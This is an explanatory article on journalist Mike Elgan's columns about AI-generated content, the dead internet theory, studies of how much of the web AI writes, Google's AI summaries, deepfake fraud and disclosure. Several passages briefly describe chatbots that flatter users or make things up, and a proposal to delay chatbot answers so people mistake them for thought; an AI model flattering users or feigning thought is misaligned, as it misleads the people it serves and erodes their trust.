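# Mike Elgan on AI-generated content, deepfakes and the decline of online information

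## Who is Mike Elgan, and what is the argument about AI-generated content?

Mike Elgan (born 1961) is an American technology journalist who writes an opinion column for Computerworld, a trade publication about business computing. In columns since September 2025, he has argued that AI-generated text, audio, images and video are crowding out human work online. He wants websites to let readers block this material and everyone who uses AI in their work to say how they use it. Elgan regularly uses AI tools himself but objects to particular uses of them.

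### Career and outlets

In The Mac Observer's interview *Tech Columnist and Author Mike Elgan*, Elgan said he started out in newspaper publishing, working with the page-layout program QuarkXPress, and found that Macs, networks and printers interested him more than local politics. He then edited technology magazines, including Windows Magazine, until 2003, according to *Mike Elgan*, a biography from the podcast network TWiT. He later became TWiT's news director and hosted its programme Tech News Today. He had written thousands of columns by the time he left the show in December 2015.

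Besides his Computerworld column, Elgan publishes *Machine Society*, a newsletter that has run for about six years. The newsletter directory Reletter lists 394 issues and puts the number of paying subscribers in the tens, so most readers probably find his argument through Computerworld. The newsletter's listed subjects include synthetic media (an older term for AI-generated content), AI glasses, virtual reality and the future of work. Issues from October 2026 covered a Midwestern city's plan to outlaw superintelligence and Anthropic's views on whether AI is conscious.

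Elgan co-hosts the podcast *Superintelligent* with Emily Forlini, a technology journalist at Fortune who previously worked at PC Mag. His son Kevin produces the show and also works at Kagi, a search company whose AI tools Elgan uses. Elgan discloses this connection. Elgan Media, the family publishing company, also lists a newsletter called The Attachment Economy, named after Elgan's phrase for businesses that once competed for people's attention and now compete for their affection.

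Elgan also often writes about the reliability of online information on a personal blog. In *The one fatal flaw in Google's 'Lake America' defense*, Elgan (2026) criticised Google for showing American users a new name for Lake Ontario on the authority of a federal database. Elgan wrote that Google had chosen the database when experts ran it by clear rules, and should have dropped it once a president could overrule them. This complaint does not involve AI, so Elgan's concern about bad information is broader than AI-generated content.

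### The terms

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. Content is AI-generated when a machine made all of it, such as a hotel description that a website owner publishes straight from a chatbot. It is AI-assisted when a person made it with some machine help, such as a cover letter that the applicant wrote and a chatbot then tightened. Loughborough University's *Be transparent when using AI* makes a similar distinction for its own community, with an "AI-generated" label for work with no human input in the final output and an "AI-supported" label for work to which AI contributed significantly. Many statistics combine AI-generated and AI-assisted content, which matters a good deal for the figures Elgan cites.

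AI slop is low-quality AI-generated content that people publish in bulk, usually for clicks or advertising money, such as a recipe site with thousands of dishes that nobody has cooked. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that shows a real person saying or doing something they didn't, such as a phone call in a manager's voice asking for an urgent bank transfer. Deepfakes first spread as nonconsensual sexual imagery, as Scientific American recounts, and have since become a routine tool for scammers. Some deepfakes are made with the subject's permission. Sora, a video generator that OpenAI has since closed, let people share their face and voice so that others could make them say almost anything (Barrington and Farid, 2026, *OpenAI Closing Its One-Stop AI Slop Shop Sora Is a Cautionary Tale*).

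The dead internet theory is a conspiracy theory that hidden powers have replaced most people online with bots to control the public. For example, a believer might see the same odd comment under ten unrelated posts and conclude that a government agency runs all the accounts.

The remaining terms concern trust:

- An AI detector is software that estimates whether a text, image or recording was made by AI. A teacher might paste an essay into one and get back a percentage.
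- A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that states where it came from and how someone edited it. A camera can sign a photograph at the moment of capture, and an editing program can add that the owner cropped it.
- An AI disclosure is an author's statement of whether and how they used AI, like a line at the foot of a newsletter.
- The liar's dividend is the benefit a guilty person gains from being able to dismiss real evidence as fake. A politician caught on a genuine recording collects it by blaming AI.

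### The columns in order

Elgan has been interested in the subject since at least 2022. That July, the FBI warned that some applicants for technology jobs were using stolen identities and deepfake video in remote interviews. Elgan wrote about the warning in Computerworld and explained that the trick was new because deepfakes had previously been cruder and fully online interviews had been rare.

Two undated, enthusiastic columns on synthetic media probably come from around the same time, since they list art made from text prompts among the "new content types". In *The one real problem with synthetic media*, Elgan called the field "arguably the most exciting realm in technology right now", and the one problem was legal risk for businesses that adopted it too soon. The companion column, *How 'synthetic media' will transform business forever*, defined synthetic media as anything produced by AI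 or with its help, including deepfakes. It also cited a forecast by the author Nina Schick that about 90% of online content might be synthetic within four years. Elgan used the number to show how big the opportunity was, though a similar number appeared as a warning in 2025.

Elgan's critical columns begin in September 2025. Specific days given below between then and January 2026 are when Elgan posted a notice on his blog, so the columns may be slightly older.

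- 28 September 2025: Computerworld's *It's time to push back against the AI internet*. Readers should demand tools that block AI content, and content companies should make blocking slop their first job.
- Late 2025: Computerworld's *The world is split between AI sloppers and stoppers*. People are taking sides over AI content, and a blocking option ought to suit both camps.
- 30 December 2025: *How AI slop bypasses reason to hack your feelings*, in Machine Society. Chinese parents who use AI to shame their adult children into marriage are ahead of a trend.
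- 15 January 2026: *In an AI-perfect world, it's time to prove you're human*, in Computerworld. Polish now looks like cheap AI, so people who want to seem authentic have to show up as themselves.
- 24 January 2026: Computerworld's *Always disclose how you use AI*. Distrust is spreading, and everyone should spell out exactly what they use AI for.
- 27 March 2026: *The ‘AI slop’ backlash kills Sora* (2026), also a Computerworld column. OpenAI's closure of its video generator belongs to a broad public turn against slop.
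- 23 May 2026: Elgan (2026), in *Google betrayed the web*, an issue of Machine Society. Google now takes publishers' work without sending them readers in return.

Elgan opens the series with the dead internet theory, which he traces to the message boards 4chan and Wizardchan in the late 2010s. He calls the theory false, but writes in Computerworld that "in practical terms, it might as well be true", because most new content online already involves AI or bots, even without the conspiracy the theory alleges. His example is Inception Point AI, whose podcast network has more than 5,000 shows hosted by over 50 AI "personalities". The company plans to create thousands more AI hosts.

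In his Google column, Elgan turns from what machines publish to how human work is funded. He says website owners let Google copy their pages because Google sent visitors back. He dates the first breach of this bargain to 2012, when Google launched its Knowledge Graph and began answering some queries on its own results page. The products Google announced in May 2026 go much further. Google trains its AI on publishers' work and then uses that work again to answer questions, so readers have less reason to visit the original site. A shopping agent does something similar to sites that depend on commissions from the products they review. If Elgan is right, human work online could shrink even if every reader preferred it to machine-made work, because the people who make it would lose their income.

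### Three complaints that run together

Elgan's columns contain at least three complaints, and it helps to pull them apart.

So much content is machine-made that human work becomes hard to find. The 5,000 podcast shows are an example, and the complaint would apply even if every sentence in them were accurate.

Some AI-generated content is false, which is a problem regardless of volume because even one video can mislead. In the Sora column, Elgan, a keen follower of Mexican history, objects to AI videos of Tenochtitlan, the Aztec island city that stood where Mexico City is now, because they give viewers a wrong idea of the place.

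Often nobody can tell whether a person or an AI made something. Elgan points out in Computerworld that AI tools can now produce emails, slide presentations, charts and voicemails, and that people increasingly assume AI made them. Even when a colleague's email is true, short and useful, the recipient may wonder whether the colleague wrote it.

A remedy for one of these problems can leave the others untouched. A filter that hides AI content reduces the volume but lets through falsehoods written by people. A label naming the maker doesn't show whether the content is accurate, and a fact-check doesn't identify the author. The word "slop" does not distinguish between these problems. In *The ‘AI slop’ backlash kills Sora*, Elgan applies it to the AI pictures used by small New York restaurants, which look nothing like the food they serve. That is a problem of false advertising. The same column covers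 mass-produced children's videos on YouTube, and it counts the publisher Hachette's decision to cancel a horror novel, over a suspicion that its author had used AI, as part of the backlash. The objection to the novel was about who wrote it, not about volume or accuracy.

In the same column, Elgan makes a complaint that fits none of the three. Parents in China post "regret videos" in which AI ages an unmarried woman and shows her bitter and alone, often in a hospital. Elgan objects to the emotional manipulation, and his objection would apply even to a clearly labeled video that made no false statement.

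### Elgan's attitude to AI

In his Computerworld column *Who's right*, Elgan calls AI "the mixed bag of the century" and faults both the enthusiasts and the pessimists. He uses AI himself, with precautions. In December 2025 he asked Google's Gemini to read the first book of Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations* and list the virtues in it, then posted the result on his blog with a note of where it came from. In May 2026 Elgan and Forlini devoted an episode of *Superintelligent* to people who use chatbots to stand up to companies, including Forlini's mother, who avoided a $5,000 insurance deductible. They also warned about chatbots that make things up or flatter the user. The show notes include a long prompt by Elgan that, among other things, forbids the chatbot to praise his questions.

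Elgan objects to a machine standing in for a person who ought to be speaking. In March 2026 he argued that good writing expresses one individual's life and thought, and that AI "will never be able to do it". In his view, a machine could imitate Hemingway or Twain but not both at once, and it has no voice of its own because it has no life of its own. This argument gives a reason to value human writing, but it is weaker evidence that readers can recognise it. Elgan says they can, because machine prose is "off" in ways that humans notice. That claim is in tension with the January column on disclosure, since authors would have much less need to declare their use of AI if readers could reliably detect it.

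His forecasts also vary in optimism. A *Superintelligent* episode of 23 February 2026 responded to what the hosts saw as relentlessly negative talk about technology, and according to its summary most AI problems are "likely temporary". The summary is weak evidence of a settled view, because it does not specify which problems, and the hosts say that AI wrote the first draft, which they then heavily edited. Three days before the episode, Elgan had written on his blog that AI "is eating the world". In April he said chatbots or slop had "captured" friends and acquaintances, much as conspiracy theories capture people, and he expected their number to keep growing. Perhaps he thinks the software's faults are temporary but the damage to people's habits will last, though he has not put it that way himself.

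### What kind of source the columns are

These are opinion pieces. Foundry's *Mike Elgan*, a speaker page from Computerworld's publisher, lists him as a contributing columnist, and he labels the Computerworld pieces as opinion when he links to them. Some of the material is first-hand, such as his complaint in August 2026 that his Google News searches were returning Instagram posts and pages in languages he could not identify, but the numbers come from other people. Elgan attributes his figures for the share of online content made by machines to "several large-scale studies" in one column and "one estimate" in the next, and he adds forecasts from "some experts". In the Google column, he cites outside studies that found people click through to websites roughly 35 to 65% less often when an AI summary appears above the search results.

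The headlines can also overstate the evidence. OpenAI said it closed Sora to concentrate on robotics. *The ‘AI slop’ backlash kills Sora* cites critics who attributed the closure to computing costs, shrinking user numbers, copyright threats and a planned stock-market listing. Of these, only the shrinking user numbers could plausibly reflect a backlash, and people also lose interest in a novelty without objecting to it. Elgan's columns are the best evidence of his views, but his claims about how much of the internet is now machine-generated depend on the studies he drew them from.

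## Is the internet now mostly made by machines?

Most of the internet is probably not made by machines yet. Two large studies from 2026 found AI-written or AI-edited text on 10% and 24% of web pages, although AI writes about half of new English-language articles. Elgan made a stronger claim in Computerworld, writing that "most internet content is indeed bots and AI". His figures come from studies and forecasts that count different things.

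### A false theory that feels true

Elgan rejects the conspiracy in the dead internet theory but thinks the theory "might as well be true". The profit motive can produce the same result as the supposed plot. Software produces an article or a podcast for much less than a person would charge, so a company can profit from advertising even with a tiny audience. Thousands of businesses can fill the web this way without coordinating.

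Some evidence supports this commercial explanation. In *DeGenTWeb*, the computer scientists He and Govindan (2026) looked for websites whose prose is mostly machine-written. These sites are more likely than others to sell goods and services, and less likely to be personal. They do less to win subscribers and seem to earn their money from one-off visits. Many also share an owner, as one would expect if businesses were building them in bulk.

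According to The Swaddle's *What the ‘Dead Internet Theory’ Predicted About the Future of Digital Life*, the theory's founding statement appeared in 2021 on a forum called Agora Road, where a user accused the US government of using AI to deceive the entire world. The user, IlluminatiPirate, complained that the internet felt "empty and devoid of people", according to Mykonos Ticker's *What to Know About the “Dead Internet” Theory*. Elgan dates the theory earlier, to the late 2010s. In September 2021, Tiffany's (2021) article in The Atlantic, *The ‘Dead-Internet Theory’ Is Wrong but Feels True*, opened with the example of Twitter accounts with similar names and pictures that all posted variations on "i hate texting", one of which got more than 48,000 likes. ChatGPT came out more than a year later, so the feeling of a dead internet is older than most of the AI content that Elgan blames for it.

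In a podcast episode of 2 March 2026, Elgan and Forlini discussed "dead internet despair" as one of a growing list of AI-related conditions, along with chatbot dependency and "AI FOMO". According to the show notes, which link to Elgan's Computerworld column *People are getting sick of AI, literally*, some of these are only pseudo-conditions, so "dead internet despair" is best read as the name of a mood, not a diagnosis.

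### Where the 74% comes from

Elgan wrote in September 2025 that AI or bots had helped generate roughly 74% of new online content. He credited several studies, but the number matches one, Law (2025), *74% of New Webpages Include AI Content*. Law works for Ahrefs, which sells tools for improving search rankings and was about to launch its own AI detector. Ahrefs ran the detector on 900,000 English-language pages, one per domain, that its crawler had first found in April 2025. The detector found some AI text on 74.2% of them.

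Suppose 100 new pages followed the same proportions:

- About 26 would have no AI text.
- About 72 would mix human and AI text.
- Two or three would be AI text throughout.

Elgan's 74 percent is the sum of the last two groups. A plumber's page about boiler repairs would count towards it even if a chatbot wrote only the introduction, and so would a chatbot's answer that a site owner published unread. If "made by AI" means that AI wrote the whole page, the figure falls to two or three percent.

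A looser definition, which counts pages written mostly by AI, gives a number in between. Law reports that AI wrote 71 to 99% of the text on 15.5% of pages, but does not make clear whether this is a share of all pages or only of the mixed ones. Adding the pages written entirely by AI would bring the total to between 14 and 18 of the 100.

Elgan fairly carefully describes the 74% as content made "with the help of" AI, but he uses it to argue that most internet content is AI and bots, which it can't show. The study covered new pages, while most of the internet is older. It also left out video, audio, social media posts and every language except English.

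The size of the mixed group is doubtful because all these figures depend on AI detectors, which make mistakes. When the marketing firm Graphite ran other detectors on a sample of online articles, one labeled 6.4% of them as mixed and another found AI-assisted text in 1.9%. The samples differ, but a gap this large suggests that Ahrefs' 72% partly reflects how its detector works.

### The 52% and the forecasts

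In his next column on the subject, Elgan wrote that AI made more than 52% of online articles as of October 2025. The likely source is Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, which came out that month. Graphite took 43,000 English-language articles published between January 2020 and May 2025 from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. (Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) gave the sample as 65,000.) Graphite counted an article as AI-generated if a detector attributed more than half of the text to AI. This test is much stricter than Ahrefs' and closer to what most people would mean by "made by AI".

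Graphite found that AI articles overtook human ones in November 2024. However, its detector also flagged 4.2% of articles from before ChatGPT's release, and people must have written nearly all of those. With that error rate, an even split would show up as about 52% AI, so the AI lead may not have been real.

Graphite also found that the AI share had been flat since May 2024. Elgan's column follows the 52% figure with a warning that the share could pass 90% the next year, without mentioning the plateau in that passage. A later Graphite study, *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, replaced the first study and averaged the results of three detectors over 55,400 articles. It put the AI share at 49.6% in early 2025, 50.9% at the end of that year and 49.9% in early 2026. Graphite suspects that growth stopped because publishers found that AI articles did badly in search.

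The 90% forecast is older than either study. Axios traces it to a 2022 report by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Nina Schick made a very similar forecast, which Elgan cited when he was still enthusiastic about synthetic media, so the two forecasts may not be independent. In September 2025 Elgan reported predictions that the share would exceed 90% by the end of that year, but in the later column he wrote that it "could pass 90%" in 2026.

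The first deadline has passed, and Graphite's figure for that quarter was 50.9%. The second deadline is a few weeks away, and no measurement of web text is close to the forecast figure. The forecasts covered all online content, so they could have been more accurate for images or video, but Elgan cites no measurement of those.

Elgan does not say who made the most extreme forecast, up to 99.99% by 2030, or how they arrived at it. *Dream machine* (2026), a book about AI and the creative economy, repeats a lower range of 90 to 99% by 2030, which includes AI-assisted work. A 99% share would mean 99 AI items for every human one, while 99.99% would mean 9,999. AI and human articles are now about equal in number, so the ratio of AI to human output would have to rise almost ten-thousandfold in about four years to reach 99.99%.

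### What the 2026 measurements show

The most useful recent studies cover both old and new web pages. In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a Pew Research Center study, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran one detector on about 490,000 English-language pages from the past five years. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages. They used two detectors and corrected the results for the detectors' estimated errors.

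| Study | What it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age with significant signs of AI | July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The same, only pages published since ChatGPT's release | July 2026 | Over a third |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language with AI-written or AI-edited text | August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | The same, only English-language pages | August 2026 | 33% |
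| He and Govindan | English websites with mostly AI-written prose | January to July 2026 | 21% |
| Graphite | New English articles, more than half AI | January to March 2026 | 50% |
| Law | New English pages with any AI text | April 2025 | 74% |

The share of pages classed as AI-generated tends to be higher when a study looks only at new pages or counts pages with even a small amount of AI text. Elgan's 74% figure reflects both choices.

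Even so, the studies disagree. Pew's 10% and the 33% from Visokay and colleagues both describe English-language pages of any age in the summer of 2026. They differ partly because Pew reports only the pages its detector flagged, while Visokay and colleagues also estimate how many AI pages their detectors missed. The true figure is still very uncertain.

Both studies show rapid growth. Visokay and colleagues found that the AI share rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year since then. At the latest rate, half of all pages would contain AI text by late 2029. Elgan's description could therefore become true of web pages within a few years, at least if AI-edited text is counted.

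This growth and Graphite's plateau can both be real. If half of new articles are AI-written and most old ones are not, the overall share keeps rising as new articles accumulate. But it should rise more slowly over time, and Visokay and colleagues found the opposite. Perhaps AI is still spreading quickly on pages that Graphite leaves out, such as product listings and business home pages, or people are using it to rewrite old pages.

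### What people actually read

In Graphite's data, people wrote 86% of the articles that ranked near the top of Google's results and 82% of those that chatbots cited, according to Particle.news' *Study Finds AI-Written Articles Now Roughly Equal Human Output Online*. If AI writes half of new articles but only 14% of the top results, people searching Google would see far less AI writing than its share of new articles suggests. Graphite did not measure visits, though it suspects that AI articles get fewer than human-written ones.

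Visokay and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ranked sites by how central they are in the web's network of links. On the most central sites, a group of a few hundred that includes WordPress.org and the Internet Archive, 11.6% of pages had AI text, compared with 27.5% on the least central. The two lowest tiers, which include a dog-walking service in Louisville and a Swedish rabbit breeder, account for almost four-fifths of the growth in AI text since late 2021. About 6% of government and university pages had AI text.

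But search engines do not keep AI content out of their results. He and Govindan ran 10,000 how-to searches on Bing in 2025, and for about two-thirds of them the top 20 results included at least one mostly machine-written site. Of the sites they could classify in the results, 13.6% were mostly machine-written. They treat this figure as a minimum because their detector misses text from the newest models.

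Bot traffic figures, by contrast, count visits. *Dream machine* cites the security firm Imperva's estimate that automated programs made 51% of web traffic. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of the web, put the machine share above 57% in 2026, according to Jewish World Review. Discussions of the dead internet theory often cite these numbers, but they don't measure who wrote the pages. If a program copies a newspaper's website a thousand times to train a chatbot, it adds at least a thousand machine visits, even though people wrote every article. On Cloudflare's figures, machines do make most visits to the web, which is probably the closest the theory comes to being literally true.

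### Inception Point AI

Elgan's main example of mass production also shows that publishing a lot does not guarantee a large audience. Inception Point AI lists 4,749 AI-generated shows on the podcast platform Spreaker, according to Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception. The company claims to publish 3,000 new episodes a week and to have had 10 million downloads since September 2023.

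Ten million downloads comes to about 2,100 per show over the whole period. At its current pace, the company would make 156,000 episodes in a year, and 10 million downloads spread across them would average about 64 each. An audience this small is worth having only if an episode costs almost nothing to make, which supports Elgan's point about cheap production. The small audiences also mean that thousands of shows can take up very little of people's listening time.

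Indicator's reporter listened to 19 episodes for an article whose headline was that the company had gone all in on AI and it shows. Bhargava, however, suggested in *Why the Podcast Company Making 5000 Episodes of AI-Slop a Week* that the company might be good news. (The 5,000 in the title is probably the number of shows.) Bhargava had listened to a gardening show whose AI host, Nigel Thistledown, introduces himself as an "occasional mediator of bird-plant disputes".

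The company's chief executive, Jeanine Wright, told The Hollywood Reporter that people who still call all AI-generated content slop are "probably lazy luddites". She also predicted that "in the near future half the people on the planet will be AI". Wright is right that AI-generated content need not be bad, but this doesn't answer the complaint about volume. Several thousand competent AI-generated gardening shows would still make it harder to find one by a gardener.

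### Google's summaries and the people who write the sources

Graphite's search figures leave out the summary that Google now often puts above the results. A person who reads only the summary has read machine-written text, even if people wrote every page it draws on. The New York Times found that one in ten of the answers in these summaries was wrong, as Columbia Journalism Review reported.

Elgan's main objection is economic. As he argued in *Google betrayed the web*, Google uses publishers' work without sending them readers. On the podcast in January 2026, he and Forlini had also accused Google of taking the advertising income those readers would have brought. They worried that Apple's deal to use Google's Gemini in Siri could make things worse, presumably because people would then get even more answers without visiting a website.

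Many publishers agree. Fortune (2025) reported that the News/Media Alliance, an industry group, has called Google's chatbot-style AI Mode "content theft". Site owners told The Star (*Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling ‘betrayed’*, 2025) that their traffic had collapsed even though they had followed Google's advice to write from experience. One of them, the outdoor gear reviewer Mike Hardaker, questioned Google's advice to publishers not to write for its search engine: "Then, well, who am I writing for?"

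Publishers also have little power to refuse. Penske Media has sued Google over the summaries. According to Improve the News's account of the case against Google, a publisher must either let Google use its journalism or disappear from search results. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, similarly complains that Google bundles its search and scraping systems.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has responded that many users still click on links when a summary is available and that the summaries will lead to "growth for high-quality content", Columbia Journalism Review reported. Google also claims that the clicks it sends to other sites have not fallen dramatically, according to Outside the Beltway's *AI is Killing the Web as We Know It*, and the company's defenders argue that the summaries send readers to a wider range of sites.

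Google and the publishers could both be right. The 35 to 65% drop in clicks that Elgan cites is a rate per search, while Google's claim is about the total. If people click half as often per search but search twice as much, the total stays the same. Even with a stable total, some publishers could have large losses if Google now spreads the clicks over more sites. Google could largely settle the question by publishing how many clicks it sends to each kind of site each year.

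If Elgan is right, lost income would raise the AI share of the web even without any increase in AI output. Suppose half of all articles are written by humans, and half of those disappear because nobody can afford to write them. The AI share would rise from 50% to 67%. Graphite's figures up to March 2026 show no such jump. This is only weak evidence against a rapid collapse of human writing, because publishers of AI articles also depend on visitors from Google and may have cut back at the same time.

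## How can people tell what and whom to believe?

People can rarely tell whether something is a deepfake by looking or listening. In pooled experiments, they judged correctly about 56% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Elgan has written little about spotting fakes. He mostly advises honest communicators to let their imperfections show and say how they use AI. But people tend to trust someone less after that person admits to using AI.

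### What Elgan has said about deepfakes and misinformation

Elgan has written little about deepfakes. Since his 2022 column on fake job applicants, he has mostly mentioned them in passing. The warning in his January 2026 column on proving you're human that deepfakes are "getting better and better" is a quote from Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram.

In their podcast of 12 January 2026, Elgan and Forlini discussed Mosseri's post and the craving for authenticity. Their show notes also link to a CNN report on Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which limited some image generation to paying subscribers after criticism of "digital undressing". The notes don't include either host's opinion of this. A fake nude humiliates the woman it shows even if everyone who sees it knows it is fake, so better detection would not help her much.

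Elgan's clearest piece on misinformation is about a false story that spread without a deepfake. Between 9 and 11 October 2026, Ukrainian drones hit three data centers belonging to Yandex, Russia's counterpart to Google. People on social media soon reported that Russian bots had gone quiet. Elgan disputed this in his newsletter of 12 October, which Reletter lists under the title "No, Ukraine strikes didn't blow up Russian disinformation on social", and noted that the story was "making Trump critics happy".

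Elgan was right. A day later, in *No, Ukraine's strikes on Yandex data centers didn't cripple Russian influence ops*, Fornusek (2026) traced the story to a Cloudflare chart of "bot" activity from Yandex's network, which fell to 54.7% after one strike and to 0.3% after another. These bots were mainly crawlers that read web pages for Yandex's search engine and had nothing to do with fake accounts on social media.

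Senior politicians repeated the claim anyway. Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, said it had become "a little easier to breathe" on many platforms, and a Polish minister cited secret-service information about a "radical decline" in bot activity. UNITED24 Media's *Russian Bot Activity Collapses by 84% After Strikes on Yandex Data Centers* attributed an even more exact figure to Ukraine. But Poland's state disinformation center recorded no significant decrease up to 11 October. The monitoring company LetsData found that Russia-linked networks had kept their weekly rhythm, according to *Russia-linked bot networks kept their weekly rhythm after drone strikes* (Vivdych, 2026). LetsData's Roman Osadchuk saw a moderate dip in posts that weekend, from both real users and bots, but thought it was a coincidence.

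The chart was genuine, so an AI detector would not have helped. People misread one word in it and, according to experts quoted in *Russian bots and influence operations 'weren't disrupted by Ukraine strikes'* (Combs, 2026), started to "see what they wanted to see". Asking what the chart measured would have cleared up the mistake in a few minutes.

### False things believed and true things doubted

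Fakes damage trust in two ways. People may believe something false, or they may stop believing something true.

In early 2024, fraudsters tricked an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong into transferring about $25 million after a video call. The other participants, including the chief financial officer, were deepfakes. Such attempts are now common. Kobie (2026) reports in *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* that the research firm Gartner found 41% of corporate security chiefs had faced deepfake attacks within a year. That figure includes unsuccessful attacks.

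After Ukraine's 2025 drone raid on Russian airfields, social media users shared a video of charred military jets that was probably AI-generated, and pro-war Russian bloggers scrambled to debunk it, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Caught in the Spider's Web*. The raid really had destroyed aircraft, which must have made the video easier to believe.

The second kind of damage includes the liar's dividend, the advantage people gain by dismissing real evidence as fake. In September 2025 a reporter asked President Trump about a video of someone throwing a bag from a White House window. Trump said it was probably AI, although the White House had already indicated to journalists that the video was real. He gained little because the bag was harmless, but he then said that if something really bad happened, he might just have to blame AI.

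Propagandists can also create doubt with fakes. Detector Media's *Another Russian fake about the Ukrainian "Flamingo" missile has been debunked* describes a video that falsely accused Ukraine's defence ministry of passing off computer graphics and old war films as footage of a new missile. Its makers had altered a real Wall Street Journal video. Anyone who believed the fake would have a reason to dismiss genuine footage of the missile later.

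Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno measured the dividend in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2025 as *The Liar's Dividend*. Participants learned of a scandal involving a politician, and some then read the politician's claim that the story was misinformation. The claim won back some support when participants had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video. The researchers ran the experiments between 2020 and 2022, before anyone could produce convincing video from a typed request, so people may now be more willing to believe a politician who dismisses a real video as fake.

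### How well people spot fakes

The best summary of the evidence is *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Alexander Diel and colleagues that pooled 56 papers with 86,155 participants. Average accuracy was 55.5%, and the margin of error included 50%, so people may have done no better than guessing. They did best on audio (62%), followed by video (57%), images (53%) and text (52%). Training and other help raised accuracy to about 65%. Deepfake generators have improved since then, so people would probably be less accurate today.

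When people are bad at spotting fakes, becoming more suspicious can lead them to reject mostly real content. Suppose a viewer is right 55% of the time about real and fake clips alike, and 10 clips in every 100 are fake. The viewer will call about 46 of the clips fake, and about 40 of those will be real. The result depends on how common fakes are. Hany Farid, an expert on digital manipulation, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* that half of widely viewed online content is fake. At that rate, the same viewer would call 50 clips fake and be wrong about 22 or 23 of them, which is little better than guessing. A cybersecurity expert quoted in CBS News' *AI deepfakes pose risks to consumers, voters and others, security experts warn* described the resulting state of mind: "When you can't tell what's legitimate, you question everything."

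Text is a partial exception. In a 2025 study, Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by humans or AI. The majority vote of five of them was wrong about only one article. This supports Elgan's claim that machine prose is "off" in ways that humans notice, as long as the text is article-length and the readers have read a lot of machine prose. The study used models from 2024 and early 2025, and most people who receive an email lack that practice and judge it alone.

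### Proving you're human

Readers who can't reliably identify machine-made work may fall back on a rule of thumb. In Computerworld's *In an AI-perfect world, it's time to prove you're human*, Elgan argues that polish has become such a rule. A polished report used to show that its author was competent and had made an effort. Now anyone can get the same polish from a chatbot in seconds, so readers can learn nothing about the author from it and may even hold it against them.

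Elgan takes this idea from Mosseri, who told Instagram's creators that "AI makes polish cheap" and that people want content that feels real. Mosseri wrote that "imperfection becomes a signal" and that rawness is now "proof". (Meta, which owns Instagram, also makes AI image generators, so Mosseri's company contributes to the problem he describes.) Elgan thinks the point "goes double" for business professionals, because if they write polished prose without AI, others will assume that "it's ChatGPT talking, not you".

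A signal works only if it is hard to fake. The argument is right that polish no longer is, but imperfection is just as easy to fake. According to *Who Gets to Be Real Online?*, which cites Michael Waters in The Atlantic, job applicants already add typos to their cover letters to show that a chatbot didn't write them. A chatbot can also add typos if someone asks it to, and once enough people do, typos will no longer help show that a person wrote the letter.

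Experiments suggest that AI text can seem more human than text written by people. In 2023 Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman published a study in which 4,600 people judged whether a person or an AI had written short self-descriptions, like those on dating and job sites. Participants did about as well as chance. They tended to take contractions, the word "I" and mentions of family as signs of a human author. When the researchers selected AI text with those features, participants rated it as human more often than text that people had written.

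Elgan's advice to show up as yourself works better when readers can check your writing against something else. A colleague can ask you about your report in person, and a columnist's regular readers can compare a new piece with thirty years of old ones, but someone reading a stranger's cover letter can do neither.

*Can This Orb Kill AI Bots?* (Bateman and Pickles, 2026) discusses a device that scans people's eyes so they can prove online that they are human. It comes from Tools for Humanity, a startup co-founded by OpenAI's Sam Altman. Bateman raised the concern that people would have to give up privacy to use the internet. Even if they accept this, a scan can show only that a human holds the account, and that person could still paste in a chatbot's words.

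### Chatbots that seem human to their own users

In *AI chatbots need 'deception mode'* (2026), a Computerworld column of 1 May, Elgan discusses how a chatbot's manner gives the false impression that it thinks and feels, even to users who know it is a chatbot. He cites an experiment in which Felicia Fang-Yi Tan and Oded Nov delayed a chatbot's answers by two, nine or 20 seconds for 240 adults. Participants generally preferred the slower answers because they took the delay for thought. The researchers suggested that developers could add short delays to answers on serious questions. Elgan objects that this would trick people into trusting the software more, though he acknowledges that the researchers warned about undue trust.

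Elgan's remedy is a law requiring every chatbot to start out as a neutral tool, without humor, empathy or claims to have feelings. A user who wanted those traits would have to press a button marked "deception mode" each time. The name is meant to remind the user that the warmth is only software. The idea comes from Jesse Gray, a bioethicist at Ghent University, who proposed it for therapy chatbots.

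The proposal would give users a choice they mostly lack today, but it might not change their reactions much. The people in the delay experiment were using a chatbot and still judged it as they would judge a person. Elgan writes that human-like language is enough to make people respond this way, and a neutral chatbot would still answer in sentences. The button also wouldn't protect third parties. If a manager asks a neutral chatbot for a condolence note and sends it to an employee, the employee may not know that a chatbot wrote it.

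### The case for always disclosing

Disclosure is meant for that employee. In *Always disclose how you use AI*, Elgan starts from professions that already have a disclosure norm. His example is the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which asks authors to disclose whether and how they used AI in its guidance, *Editors' Role in Ensuring Responsible Use of AI*. A machine-written summary of the column also lists legal regulators and commercial platforms. Some American judges, for instance, have required lawyers to declare AI use in court filings since 2023, and Amazon requires people who publish through its Kindle service to tell it about AI-generated text.

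Elgan then extends the norm to everyone because, he writes in Computerworld, professionals who would never call themselves content creators still "create content". If an author says exactly what the AI did, readers can know how it was used instead of having only a vague suspicion.

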